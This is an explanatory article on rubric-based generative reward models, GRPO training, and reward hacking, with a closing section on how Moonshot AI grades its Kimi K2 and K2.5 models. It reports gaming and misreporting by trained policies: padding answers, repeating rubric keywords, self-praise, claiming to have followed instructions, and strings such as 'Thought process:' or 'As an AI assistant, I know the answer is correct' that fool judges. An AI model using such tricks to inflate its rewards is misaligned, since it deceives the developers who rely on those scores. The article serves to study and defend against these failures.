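# Generative Reward Models with Several Rubrics as a Defence Against Reward Hacking

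## Training a language model on graded answers, and how it goes wrong

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. Its developers then train it further so that it answers questions, writes code or follows instructions the way they want. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A short program can grade the answer to a maths problem, but no program can do the same for a short story or a piece of medical advice, so developers often have a second language model assess each answer against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria. This kind of grader, called a generative reward model (GRM), writes out an assessment and derives a score from it.

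Such graders have flaws and preferences, and a model trained on their scores can learn to exploit both. Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a countermeasure in one sentence. The team used several alternative rubrics, tailored to different kinds of task, to guard against "reward hacking and overfitting to a single preference signal". Whether this can work depends on how scores change a model and what those two problems are.

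### The training loop

Researchers call the model in training the policy and the grading model the judge. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical training loop. The policy, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave each answer a reward between 0 and 1. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) then adjusted the policy's parameters to make the higher-scoring answers of the 16 more probable and the lower-scoring ones less probable. The slightly changed policy then answered the next batch of prompts, and the process repeated.

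"Better" here means better than the other answers to the same prompt. The quantity that expresses this is the advantage. In its simplest form it is the reward minus the group mean:

advantage of answer i = Rᵢ − μ

Here Rᵢ is the answer's reward and μ the average reward of the group. GRPO in its original form also divides by the group's standard deviation σ, which measures how far the rewards spread:

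advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same advantage applies to every word of the answer, so training reinforces the padding in a good answer as strongly as the substance.

Because of the subtraction, only differences in score within a group affect training, so a judge that is equally generous to all answers changes nothing. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) consider eight attempts at one maths problem, each marked right or wrong. If all eight get the same mark, the model has either no success to imitate or no failure to move away from, and the group gives no training signal. They put the share of such groups at 44% on a collection of 215,608 maths problems.

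The division by σ is more contentious. If one of the eight attempts is right, its advantage is 0.875 without the division and 2.65 with it. If four are right, each of those four has an advantage of 0.5 without it and 1 with it. Dividing therefore shifts weight towards prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) says that the division makes training steadier but introduces this bias. By contrast, the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that dividing can make the updates unstable when almost all answers get the same reward, because σ is then tiny. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division, and Kimi Team also subtract only the mean.

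If a language model judge gives three answers a score of 0.87 and a fourth 0.89, the fourth answer's advantage is 0.015 before dividing by the group's standard deviation and 1.73 after, even though the gap may be only noise in the judge's scoring.

Developers usually also limit how far the policy moves from its starting model. They subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how much their probabilities for the same answers differ.

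### Rubrics and the reward they yield

A rubric is a written set of criteria, usually weighted. The judge decides for each criterion whether the answer meets it, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

r = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each w is a criterion's weight, and each v is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable between prompts with short and long rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics had 7 to 20 criteria.

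Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, sketch a medical rubric with three criteria. Two heavy ones reward the right diagnosis and the recognition of an emergency, and a light one rewards a mention of the usual treatment. Take a patient with fever, a stiff neck and confusion, where the right diagnosis is bacterial meningitis and the usual treatment is antibiotics. Let the heavy criteria weigh 1.0 each and the light one 0.3, the values that Gunjal and colleagues gave to "essential" and "optional" criteria. Suppose the policy writes four answers:

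| Answer | Diagnosis (1.0) | Emergency (1.0) | Treatment (0.3) | Reward | Advantage, mean only | Advantage, divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.00 | +0.36 | +1.07 |
| B | met | met | not met | 0.87 | +0.23 | +0.68 |
| C | met | not met | met | 0.57 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| D | not met | not met | met | 0.13 | −0.51 | −1.53 |

Training makes answer C less likely even though it names the right disease, because A and B scored higher. The policy receives only one number per answer, so it has no information about which criterion C failed.

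### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

That number, the training reward, stands in for the quality the designers want. Reward hacking means raising it in ways the designers would reject. Suppose a version of answer D kept the wrong diagnosis and didn't tell the patient to go to hospital, but added the sentence "I have taken full account of how urgent this is". If the judge gave credit for the emergency criterion, the reward would rise from 0.13 to 0.57, and training would make such sentences more common. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists this repetition of a rubric's keywords among the ways policies exploit wording, along with padding an answer to make it look complete. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), attributes much of the problem to compressing complicated aims into one number, which lets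 a policy score highly through features that merely tend to accompany quality.

Several exact definitions are in use, and they disagree about when hacking has begun. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as training that increases the bias term while true quality stagnates or falls. One of their biases is self-praise, which they deliberately built into a judge, and the policy learned to produce it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only once its true quality has dropped below that of the model it started from. If a run's true quality rises a great deal and then loses half of that gain, it is hacking by Wang and colleagues' definition but not by this one.

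In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked which stand-in rewards can be hacked. In one of their examples, a robot has three equally important rooms to clean but is rewarded only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, while one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 despite doing twice as much good. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders. They prove that when all policies are allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike. Nearly every training reward is therefore hackable in principle, though the theorem gives no estimate of how soon ordinary training leads to hacking.

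Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. (Reward models of this older kind output a score with no written assessment.) The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used those labels to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small model's score and tracked the gold score as well. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

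The curves were regular enough for formulas. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

R = d(α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score,

R = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α measures the early benefit of optimising, and β measures the damage that builds up with distance. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. A policy with six billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion but peaked at almost the same distance. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

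Overoptimisation is the stage after the peak, when the training reward keeps rising while a reference evaluation falls. A reference evaluation is a separate and preferably stronger measure of quality that isn't used in training. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers may reliably be better among ordinary answers, so the reward model learns to score length highly. Optimisation then makes answers so long that extra length no longer goes with higher quality. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

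Gao and colleagues used a model as their gold standard, so their curves leave out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want, which they acknowledge is a second source of overoptimisation. Their models also date from the GPT-3 era. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and small models of 0.6 to 4 billion, to study how far one can optimise with a given amount of preference data. With M labelled comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the true gain grows roughly like √min(K, log M). Beyond the point where K matches log M, more optimisation brings no benefit and risks a decline. More data moves that point slowly, so going from ten thousand comparisons to a hundred million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

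A judge with a rubric does not learn from comparisons in this way, so the coefficients do not apply to it. The divergence still appears with rubrics. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that rewards from a weak judge rose far faster than those from a panel of three stronger models.

### Overfitting to one preference signal

Reward hacking requires a grader that rewards something it should not. A policy can also go wrong under a grader that makes no mistakes, by overfitting to one preference signal. It learns that grader's preferences so closely that its gains disappear under other reasonable graders. The grader's preference is legitimate, but it is only one of several that sensible readers hold.

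For example, *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) had language models pick the better of two stories. A judge built on OLMo-2 favoured the shorter story, while one built on Zephyr favoured the longer, and further training had strengthened both preferences. Either preference is defensible, but training a policy on the Zephyr judge's verdicts would reward longer and longer stories, which the OLMo-2 judge would tend to mark down. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three of four judges and none in the fourth, and warns that overall agreement with human preferences, a usual check on a judge's quality, can hide such differences.

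It can be hard to tell whether a judge's preference is a taste or a flaw. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed five judges pairs of responses with the same content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On 30 of these pairs, four of the judges chose the formatted version between 73% and 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. A mild preference for headings is a taste, but choosing them almost every time looks more like a bias. Designers have to decide how strong a preference they would endorse, because they can't determine that from the score alone.

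Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. When the rubric has gaps, even a strong judge rewards more complete answers because the criteria include completeness, while accuracy and concision decline. Completeness is a legitimate goal, but few designers would accept less accurate and less concise answers to get it.

Both problems show up in the same way, as a gain that fails to transfer to another grader. Adding a term for taste to the sum of Wang and colleagues makes the reason plain:

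score from grader A = shared quality + A's errors + A's tastes + noise

Training against grader A can raise any of the first three terms. When grader B scores the same answers, the only gains that remain come from shared quality and from errors and tastes that B has in common with A. The size of the drop doesn't show whether A was wrong or just had narrow tastes. To find out, someone has to read the answers and judge whether the designers would have accepted what A rewarded. The remedy for an error is a better judge or a better-worded criterion, while the remedy for a narrow taste is to add graders with different tastes.

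Some gains remain when a different model does the grading. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) improved a research agent's written instructions without changing its parameters, then had a judge from another model family re-score 12 tasks. The gain was 0.129 under the new judge, compared with 0.069 under the original judges. Twelve tasks is a small sample, but a gain that is larger under an unrelated judge is hard to attribute to the original judges' biases.

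A high score that holds up under a different grader is still weaker evidence than it seems, because graders can share errors. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), exploits found against two judges partly worked on a judge from another model family, while exploits found against a third hardly did. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a more worrying case. Some of its policies learned to write adversarial outputs, which earn high marks by exploiting the judge. These outputs scored well with a gold-standard judge and on Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark scored by a language model, even though the policies had never trained against those graders.

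## Rule-based verifiers, binary judges and generative reward models

Developers can grade a policy's outputs with a short program, a model that outputs only a number, a judge that returns only pass or fail, or a language model that writes an assessment. These graders differ in how much information the reward can carry and in how the policy can inflate it.

| Grader | Input | Output | What it can express |
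|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based verifier | The answer and an answer key or test suite | Usually 0 or 1 | Whether the answer passes a fixed check |
| Scalar reward model | The prompt and the answer | One number | How strongly people would tend to prefer the answer, without reasons |
| Binary judge | The prompt and the answer, often with a reference answer | Pass or fail | Whether the answer as a whole is acceptable |
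| Generative reward model | The prompt, one or more answers and often a rubric | A critique and a grade | Degrees of quality, with reasons |

### Programs that check answers

For a maths problem, a rule-based verifier extracts the final answer, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the answer key. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code against a set of tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises developers to make tasks checkable this way whenever they can. A rule-based verifier gives the same answer the same score every time and takes almost no compute to run. Developers can also read its rules to see what it rewards.

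Rule-based verifiers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three that are widely used for maths. More than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct, but they rejected about 14% of correct answers. Handwritten rules can fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes", for example. On general science questions, a rule-based verifier rejected more than 40% of correct answers. The verifiers also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, because they misjudged many answers to the complex problems that only strong models solve.

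Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck every answer that the rule-based verifier rejected. A policy trained with this hybrid grader averaged 57.3 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0 for one trained with the rule-based verifier alone, but training took about a quarter longer. The hybrid grader still needs an answer key, which most open-ended requests don't have.

### Scalar reward models

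The older approach to open-ended tasks is a scalar reward model. Human labellers read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the model learns to give the chosen answer a higher number. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out the usual formula, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

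r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, a labeller is equally likely to prefer either answer. If one score is higher by 1, the chance that the labeller prefers that answer is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with another, and adding 5 to every score changes no prediction.

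A scalar reward model is fast because it outputs a score without generating text. But the score comes without an explanation, and developers have to collect new comparisons to add a criterion.

### From verdicts to critiques

A binary judge needs no such labels. It is a language model instructed to return pass or fail, and it can recognise a correct answer in an unusual form.

A generative reward model states its criteria or receives them in a rubric, uses them to write a critique of the answer, and then writes a grade, which a program extracts from the text. Because language models generate text in order, the critique can influence the grade.

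Mahan and colleagues tested how much it helps to reason in writing before judging. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, pick the better of two answers in held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 61,000 comparisons. Its choices matched the labels 52.25% of the time when it had to choose at once, barely better than guessing, and 67.75% of the time when it reasoned in writing first.

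They then trained the model on its own critiques, favouring those that ended in the right choice over those that ended in the wrong one. The trained model reached 73.9% on UltraFeedback, about the same as a scalar reward model. But on RewardBench, a benchmark with comparisons from other sources, it reached 81.9%, while no trained model that skipped the reasoning got above 78.9%.

A second experiment, on maths, code and logic problems, gave a starker result. The scalar model was right on about 94% of held-out pairs from its training collection, and the critique-writing model on 90.2%. On the reasoning pairs in RewardBench, the scalar model did worse than chance, while the critique-writing model was right on 87.2%.

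A judge can write a critique and still apply bad criteria. In one of Mahan and colleagues' examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer names a dolphin and a shark, and the other lists sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge writes a long assessment under headings such as depth and level of detail, and chooses the longer list. The trained judge points out that the user asked for two and chooses the shorter answer.

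### Pointwise and pairwise grading

Mahan and colleagues use a pairwise judge, which compares two answers and picks the better one. A pointwise grader scores each answer separately. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RIGHTDIFF* for comparing answers side by side, since a preference may depend on a few differences that no one would think to list from the prompt alone.

GRPO, however, needs one number per answer. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, whereas pointwise grading takes 16 grades. A cheaper pairwise method compares each answer with one fixed reference answer and converts the probability p of beating it into a score:

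score relative to the reference = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula solved for r₁ − r₂. An answer with a 50% chance of beating the reference scores 0, and one with an 80% chance scores 1.39.

Pairwise judges also tend to pick one answer even when two are equally good, and they can't grade a single answer. Pointwise judges can, but if they grade in whole numbers from 1 to 10, many answers of different quality will get the same score.

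### Criteria that the judge writes itself

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a pointwise judge developed by DeepSeek and Tsinghua University that addresses the problem of ties and doesn't need a rubric from outside. The judge reads the prompt and all the answers, writes principles for the case, writes a critique based on them, and grades each answer from 1 to 10.

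Liu and colleagues trained the judge in two stages. They first sampled many of its judgements on comparisons with a known best answer, discarded judgements that disagreed with the label and comparisons that the judge always got right, and fine-tuned it on the rest. They then trained it with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if it gave the best answer the strictly highest grade and −1 otherwise.

When grading, the judge can repeat the whole process with different principles each time and add up the grades. If one answer receives 7, 8 and 7 in three rounds and another receives 7, 7 and 7, they tie in the first round but their totals are 22 and 21. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers before each round so that a preference for the first or last position would not build up. They also trained a second model to predict which judgements were sound, and kept only the half it rated highest.

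The scores below are averages over four sets of comparisons for the version with 27 billion parameters.

| How the judge produced its grades | Average score |
|---|---|
| One judgement, no principles | 67.5 |
| One judgement, with principles | 69.9 |
| Sum of 8 judgements | 70.6 |
| Sum of 32 judgements | 71.0 |
| Sum of the 16 best-rated of 32 judgements | 72.8 |

Repetition helps more than the table shows, because the single judgements in the table always used the most probable next word, whereas repeated judgements need some randomness to differ. One randomised judgement scored 67.9, so summing 32 of them gained 3.1 points. Summing reduces the effect of one badly chosen principle or careless critique, but a preference that appears in every round stays in the total.

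The quality of the principles mattered too. In a preliminary test on difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o scored 76.1 without principles, 75.9 with principles it had written itself, and 77.8 with only those principles that had led to correct grades. This selection isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the right answer.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is much slower than a scalar model of the same size. It was also less accurate on questions with checkable answers, scoring 59.8 compared with 66.7 for a scalar model built on the same base. They tested only how well the judge ranks existing answers and did not train a policy on its grades.

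### What finer grades add and what they cost

Grades can provide a training signal when a binary judge would give every answer in a group the same mark. Suppose a policy writes four answers to a prompt and all four pass a binary judge. Every advantage is then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A generative reward model might grade the same answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6. The mean is 0.7, so training favours the first answer over the rest.

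The last two columns of the table show the drawback in a case where answer C has a confident tone and the judge wrongly adds 0.3 for it.

| Answer | Binary reward | Advantage | Grade | Advantage | Grade with tone bias | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.9 | +0.125 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.075 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.125 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.175 |

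Training now reinforces C as strongly as A and makes B less likely, even though B and its grade have not changed. Under the binary judge, the tone would not have raised C's reward, because C had already passed. A binary judge rewards a bias only when the bias turns a fail into a pass, while a finer scale can reward it in every answer.

Random noise in the grades enters in the same way, but it tends to cancel out over many prompts, while a bias towards confident answers does not.

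Another weakness of a graded rubric is that points gained on one criterion can make up for points lost on another. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies that miss the main decision in a case and earn the points back with material nobody asked for.

### How policies fool each grader

How much damage an error does depends on whether the policy can cause it. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and start from a simple calculation for graders that output 0 or 1. Let a be the share of wrong answers that pass and b the share of right answers that fail. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a, so the difference that training can use is

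J = 1 − a − b

On MATH-500, a standard set of maths problems, one study found that a rule-based verifier passed no wrong answers and failed 10.4% of right ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model judge passed 33.6% of wrong answers and failed 16.2% of right ones, so its J was about 0.50.

If the errors are random, a smaller J mostly slows learning. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which left J at 0.2. The policy still reached 72.02% on MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

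Errors that a policy can trigger are far more harmful. In another experiment, researchers altered a verifier for arithmetic tasks to accept a wrong answer if the response contained the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under the correct verifier. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not learn to use it.

Reward hacking of rule-based verifiers usually exploits gaps in their checks. Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, the attacker found a repair known to be wrong that still passed the tests. In a set of logic puzzles, models had to find a general rule, but the verifier checked only the labels that the rule should produce. Trained models learned to list the labels instead, in one case on 74% of the hard puzzles. *Before the Model Learns the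 Bug* (2026) found similar faults in verifiers for maths, code and tool calls, and recommends testing a verifier with many odd inputs before training.

Incomplete tests don't always do harm, however. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers trained a policy on programming tasks with incomplete tests. The gaps in the tests inflated the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks barely changed, and the policy did not learn to seek out the gaps.

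Binary judges also sometimes pass answers with no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o passed a lone colon up to 35% of the time. The large open models Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B passed the words "Thought process:" alone 60% to 90% of the time. These judges date from 2024, and developers can train newer ones to reject such strings.

Policies find these weaknesses in training. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the policy's outputs turned into "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Fine-tuning the judge on the strings it had wrongly accepted prevented the collapses, but a new search found other strings that it still wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

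Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to check maths answers, which made it more accurate on ordinary answers. When they used this model as the judge in training, the policy's reward jumped after about 450 steps while its accuracy, as measured by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish.

Huang and colleagues compared this judge, which reasons in writing, with one that outputs only a verdict. The verdict-only judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. The researchers suggest that an attacker can steer written reasoning. An answer that opens with "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct" can lead the judge to accept the claim and reason from there. Such openings fooled their fine-tuned judge 35% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 1.3% of the time.

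Mahan and colleagues found that written reasoning made judges better, but they measured accuracy on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues measured resistance to a policy searching for weaknesses. A judge can improve on the first measure while getting worse on the second, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. The comparison is also limited because the two judges differed in their training as well as in whether they wrote out their reasoning.

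Judges that give grades are easier to exploit gradually. A policy can make its answers slightly longer, better formatted or more confident and gain a little reward each time. The hard section of RM-Bench, a benchmark of answer pairs, tests for this by giving the worse answer the more polished style. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) tested two eight-billion-parameter judges on 300 such pairs, after training both to reason before choosing. One was right 50.3% of the time and the other 61.0%, so the polished style cancelled out most or all of their ability to recognise the better content.

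Splitting the judgement into separate criteria narrows each question, but the answers can still be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 18 judges on the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items. Accuracy, averaged over met and unmet items, ranged from 56% to 85%.

### Poor rubrics and unsupported critiques

Kawabata and Sugawara found that a good rubric helps a judge look past style. They used each judge's base model to write five rubrics for every pair, then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics from 1 to 5. They used the 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor one (1 or 2).

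| Rubric given to the judge | Judge built on Tulu3-8B | Judge built on Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

With a poor rubric, both judges lost more than ten points, and the weaker one did worse than chance. The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the better answer from the worse one, so the ratings were not independent of the result. Even so, both judges clearly followed their rubrics, including the bad ones.

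Kawabata and Sugawara's remedy, C2, teaches the judge to reject misleading rubrics. For each comparison, they sampled 16 rubrics, measured how each one changed the base model's probability for the right choice, and kept the most helpful and the most misleading. They trained a rubric writer to produce rubrics like the helpful ones, and trained the judge to label a rubric as helpful or misleading before using it. If the judge labels the rubric misleading, it starts again without one.

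When the mix of rubrics was varied from nine good ones for every poor one to the reverse, an ordinary judge built on Qwen3-8B fell from 73% to 52%, while the C2 judge fell only from 76% to 70%. The weaker Tulu3 judge sometimes rejected good rubrics, and it did slightly worse than the ordinary judge when nearly all the rubrics were good.

A judge can also go wrong with a sensible rubric if its critique has little to do with its choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trace this to the usual reward for training generative reward models, which depends only on whether the final choice matches the label. A judge can therefore pick the longer answer, write criterion verdicts that support the pick, and earn full reward whenever the longer answer happens to be better.

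Their method, STEP-GRM, rewards the intermediate steps as well. A second model, trained in advance and then frozen, compares the two answers on a single criterion and decides which is better or whether they tie. It isn't given the other criteria or the judge's final choice. The judge earns extra reward for each criterion on which it agrees with this model. The judge also learns from high-quality reference rubrics, which it needs only during training.

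Chen and colleagues compared the judges with human feedback from a dataset called HelpSteer3.

| Training of the judge | Final choice correct | Criterion verdicts correct | Criteria consistent with human reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a stronger model's judgements | 72.75% | 58.62% | 30.18% |
| Reinforcement learning on the final choice only | 74.93% | 54.28% | 27.43% |
| STEP-GRM | 76.68% | 65.75% | 35.25% |

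Rewarding the judge only for its final choice improved its choices but made its reasons worse. This matters for rubric-based training, where every wrong verdict on a criterion directly changes the reward. A developer who checks only how often the judge picks the better answer would not notice that its reasons had become worse.

Part of STEP-GRM's gain could reflect preferences shared by the Qwen models used in its training and evaluation. One Qwen model wrote the judgements used to train the judge and the frozen model, and another turned the human feedback into reference criteria and scored the judges against them.

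*RIGHTDIFF*, by an overlapping team, trains a judge to list the differences between two answers, mark which ones matter, and build a rubric from those. The judge's reward is zero if its final choice is wrong. If the choice is right, the reward depends on how well the listed differences and criteria match reference evidence. Correct judgements can therefore earn different rewards, which restores the training signal in groups where every sampled judgement reaches the right choice.

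The judge is itself a policy in this kind of training, and it can hack its own reward. Chen, Huang and colleagues describe how a judge could write one vague statement that matches several pieces of reference evidence, or list dozens of differences until some match. Their scoring therefore lets each statement match only one piece of evidence, and ignores any statements beyond the number of pieces in the reference.

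The measured gains in policy performance from better judgements are modest. Chen, Zhao and colleagues used several reward models to choose training examples for the same seven-billion-parameter model, then averaged its results on two benchmarks of open-ended requests. The model scored 48.8 when trained with STEP-GRM. It scored 47.1 with a rubric-based judge that lacked this supervision, and the same with Skywork-RM, a scalar reward model that writes no critique.

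## How the Kimi models are graded

Moonshot AI trains its Kimi models with a combination of programs, binary judges and generative reward models. It grades with several rubrics, a practice based on the scheme it published for an earlier model in the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025).

### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Kimi K2 is a language model with about a trillion parameters, released in July 2025. Its training rewards for maths, logic and programming came from answer keys and test suites. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 graded its own responses.

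K2 wrote several answers to a prompt. It then acted as the judge, a role Moonshot calls the critic, and ranked the answers by comparing them in pairs against a combination of rubrics. The resulting preferences were the reward for reinforcement learning.

Moonshot combined core rubrics, which express values it wants its assistant to have, with prescriptive rubrics, which aim to eliminate reward hacking. Its data team also wrote rubrics by hand for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot could mark a rubric as mandatory, but the judge had some freedom to weigh the rubrics against its own preferences. Because the weights are not fixed, a reader of the rubrics can't work out how much a given fault lowers an answer's grade.

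Moonshot's description gives no formula for turning a ranking into a reward. Suppose each of four answers earns a reward equal to the fraction of the other three that it beats. The rewards are then 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Subtracting their mean of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5, +0.17, −0.17 and −0.5, before any division by σ. These numbers are the same whether the answers differ greatly or hardly at all. A ranking without ties therefore gives a training signal even when the four answers are equally good, and that signal pushes the policy towards whatever small feature the judge happens to prefer.

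Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mix of public and in-house preference data to make it a competent judge. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept updating the judge using K2's attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems. Comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key regularly reveals its mistakes. Moonshot expects this training to improve the judge on tasks without an answer key too.

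That seems plausible for faults such as a gap in an argument, which occur in essays as well as in proofs. But an answer key can't show whether an essay is too long or a joke isn't funny, so it doesn't correct the judge's preferences in such matters. A model that grades itself may also accept its own factual errors, since whatever led it to write a wrong date can also lead it to mark that date as correct.

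### K2's rubrics and their side effect

Moonshot printed the core and prescriptive rubrics in an appendix.

| Rubric | Kind | What it asks of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity and relevance | Core | Meet the user's need briefly, avoid long lists, and give one clear answer where the user expects a choice |
| Conversational fluency and engagement | Core | Keep the conversation natural, offer relevant observations, and suit the tone to the situation |
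| Objective and grounded interaction | Core | Keep to the substance of the request, without flattery or remarks about the question itself |
| Initial praise | Prescriptive | Do not open with a compliment to the user or the question |
| Explicit justification | Prescriptive | Do not explain why the answer is good or how well it meets the request |

Each prescriptive rubric blocks an easy way to raise the score, but a ban only works against a trick that someone has already noticed. The phrase "Great question!", for example, could pass for the engagement that a core rubric rewards. A closing sentence claiming that the answer covers everything could sway a judge looking for completeness, much like the self-praise that Wang and colleagues' policy learned.

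The commentary *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) defends rough categories like these, arguing that a rubric needn't capture every nuance of good writing if its categories are consistent enough to guide improvement and specific enough to resist gaming. The ban on initial praise is specific enough, since anyone can check an opening sentence. "Conversational fluency" is much less specific and leaves a lot to the judge's taste.

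Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous. It says this is because the rule against self-assessment also penalises disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and because the preference for clarity rewards a single decisive answer.

Suppose a user describes a rash and asks what it is. One answer names the most likely condition and stops. Another names the same condition, mentions two that look similar, and warns that a description isn't enough to be sure. These rubrics favour the first answer, although the second is better advice. A stronger judge wouldn't solve this, because it would be applying the rubrics correctly. Having several rubrics doesn't help either, because the two that cause the problem both favour the first answer.

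None of the five rubrics directly measures whether an answer is true. Moonshot covers part of this with a separate judge that checks each sentence of an answer for factual claims unsupported by the material the model was given. The judge's verdicts also serve as a reward, so the policy can no longer gain by inventing details that appear nowhere in that material. A claim can still be false if the material itself is wrong.

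When an instruction has several requirements, a program checks those it can measure, such as length, and a judge assesses those that need interpretation. Moonshot added what it calls a hack-check layer to catch answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. For example, a policy might write "I have kept this simple enough for a child" above a paragraph full of technical terms.

A rubric can produce a yes-or-no verdict instead of a fine-grained score, as it did in K2's safety work. One model wrote prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, K2 responded, and a judge used a rubric for the task to decide whether the attack had succeeded.

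### Kimi K2.5 extends the method to agents

Kimi K2.5, published in February 2026, also works with images and video. Kimi Team chose its rewards by task:

| Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and agentic tasks with checkable solutions | A rule-based check of the outcome |
| Finding objects or points in an image | A score that counts both misses and false detections, with partial credit for near matches |
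| Outlining a region of an image | The overlap between the drawn region and the correct one |
| Reading text in an image | The number of character edits needed to reach the correct text, relative to its length |
| Counting objects | The difference between the answer and the correct number |
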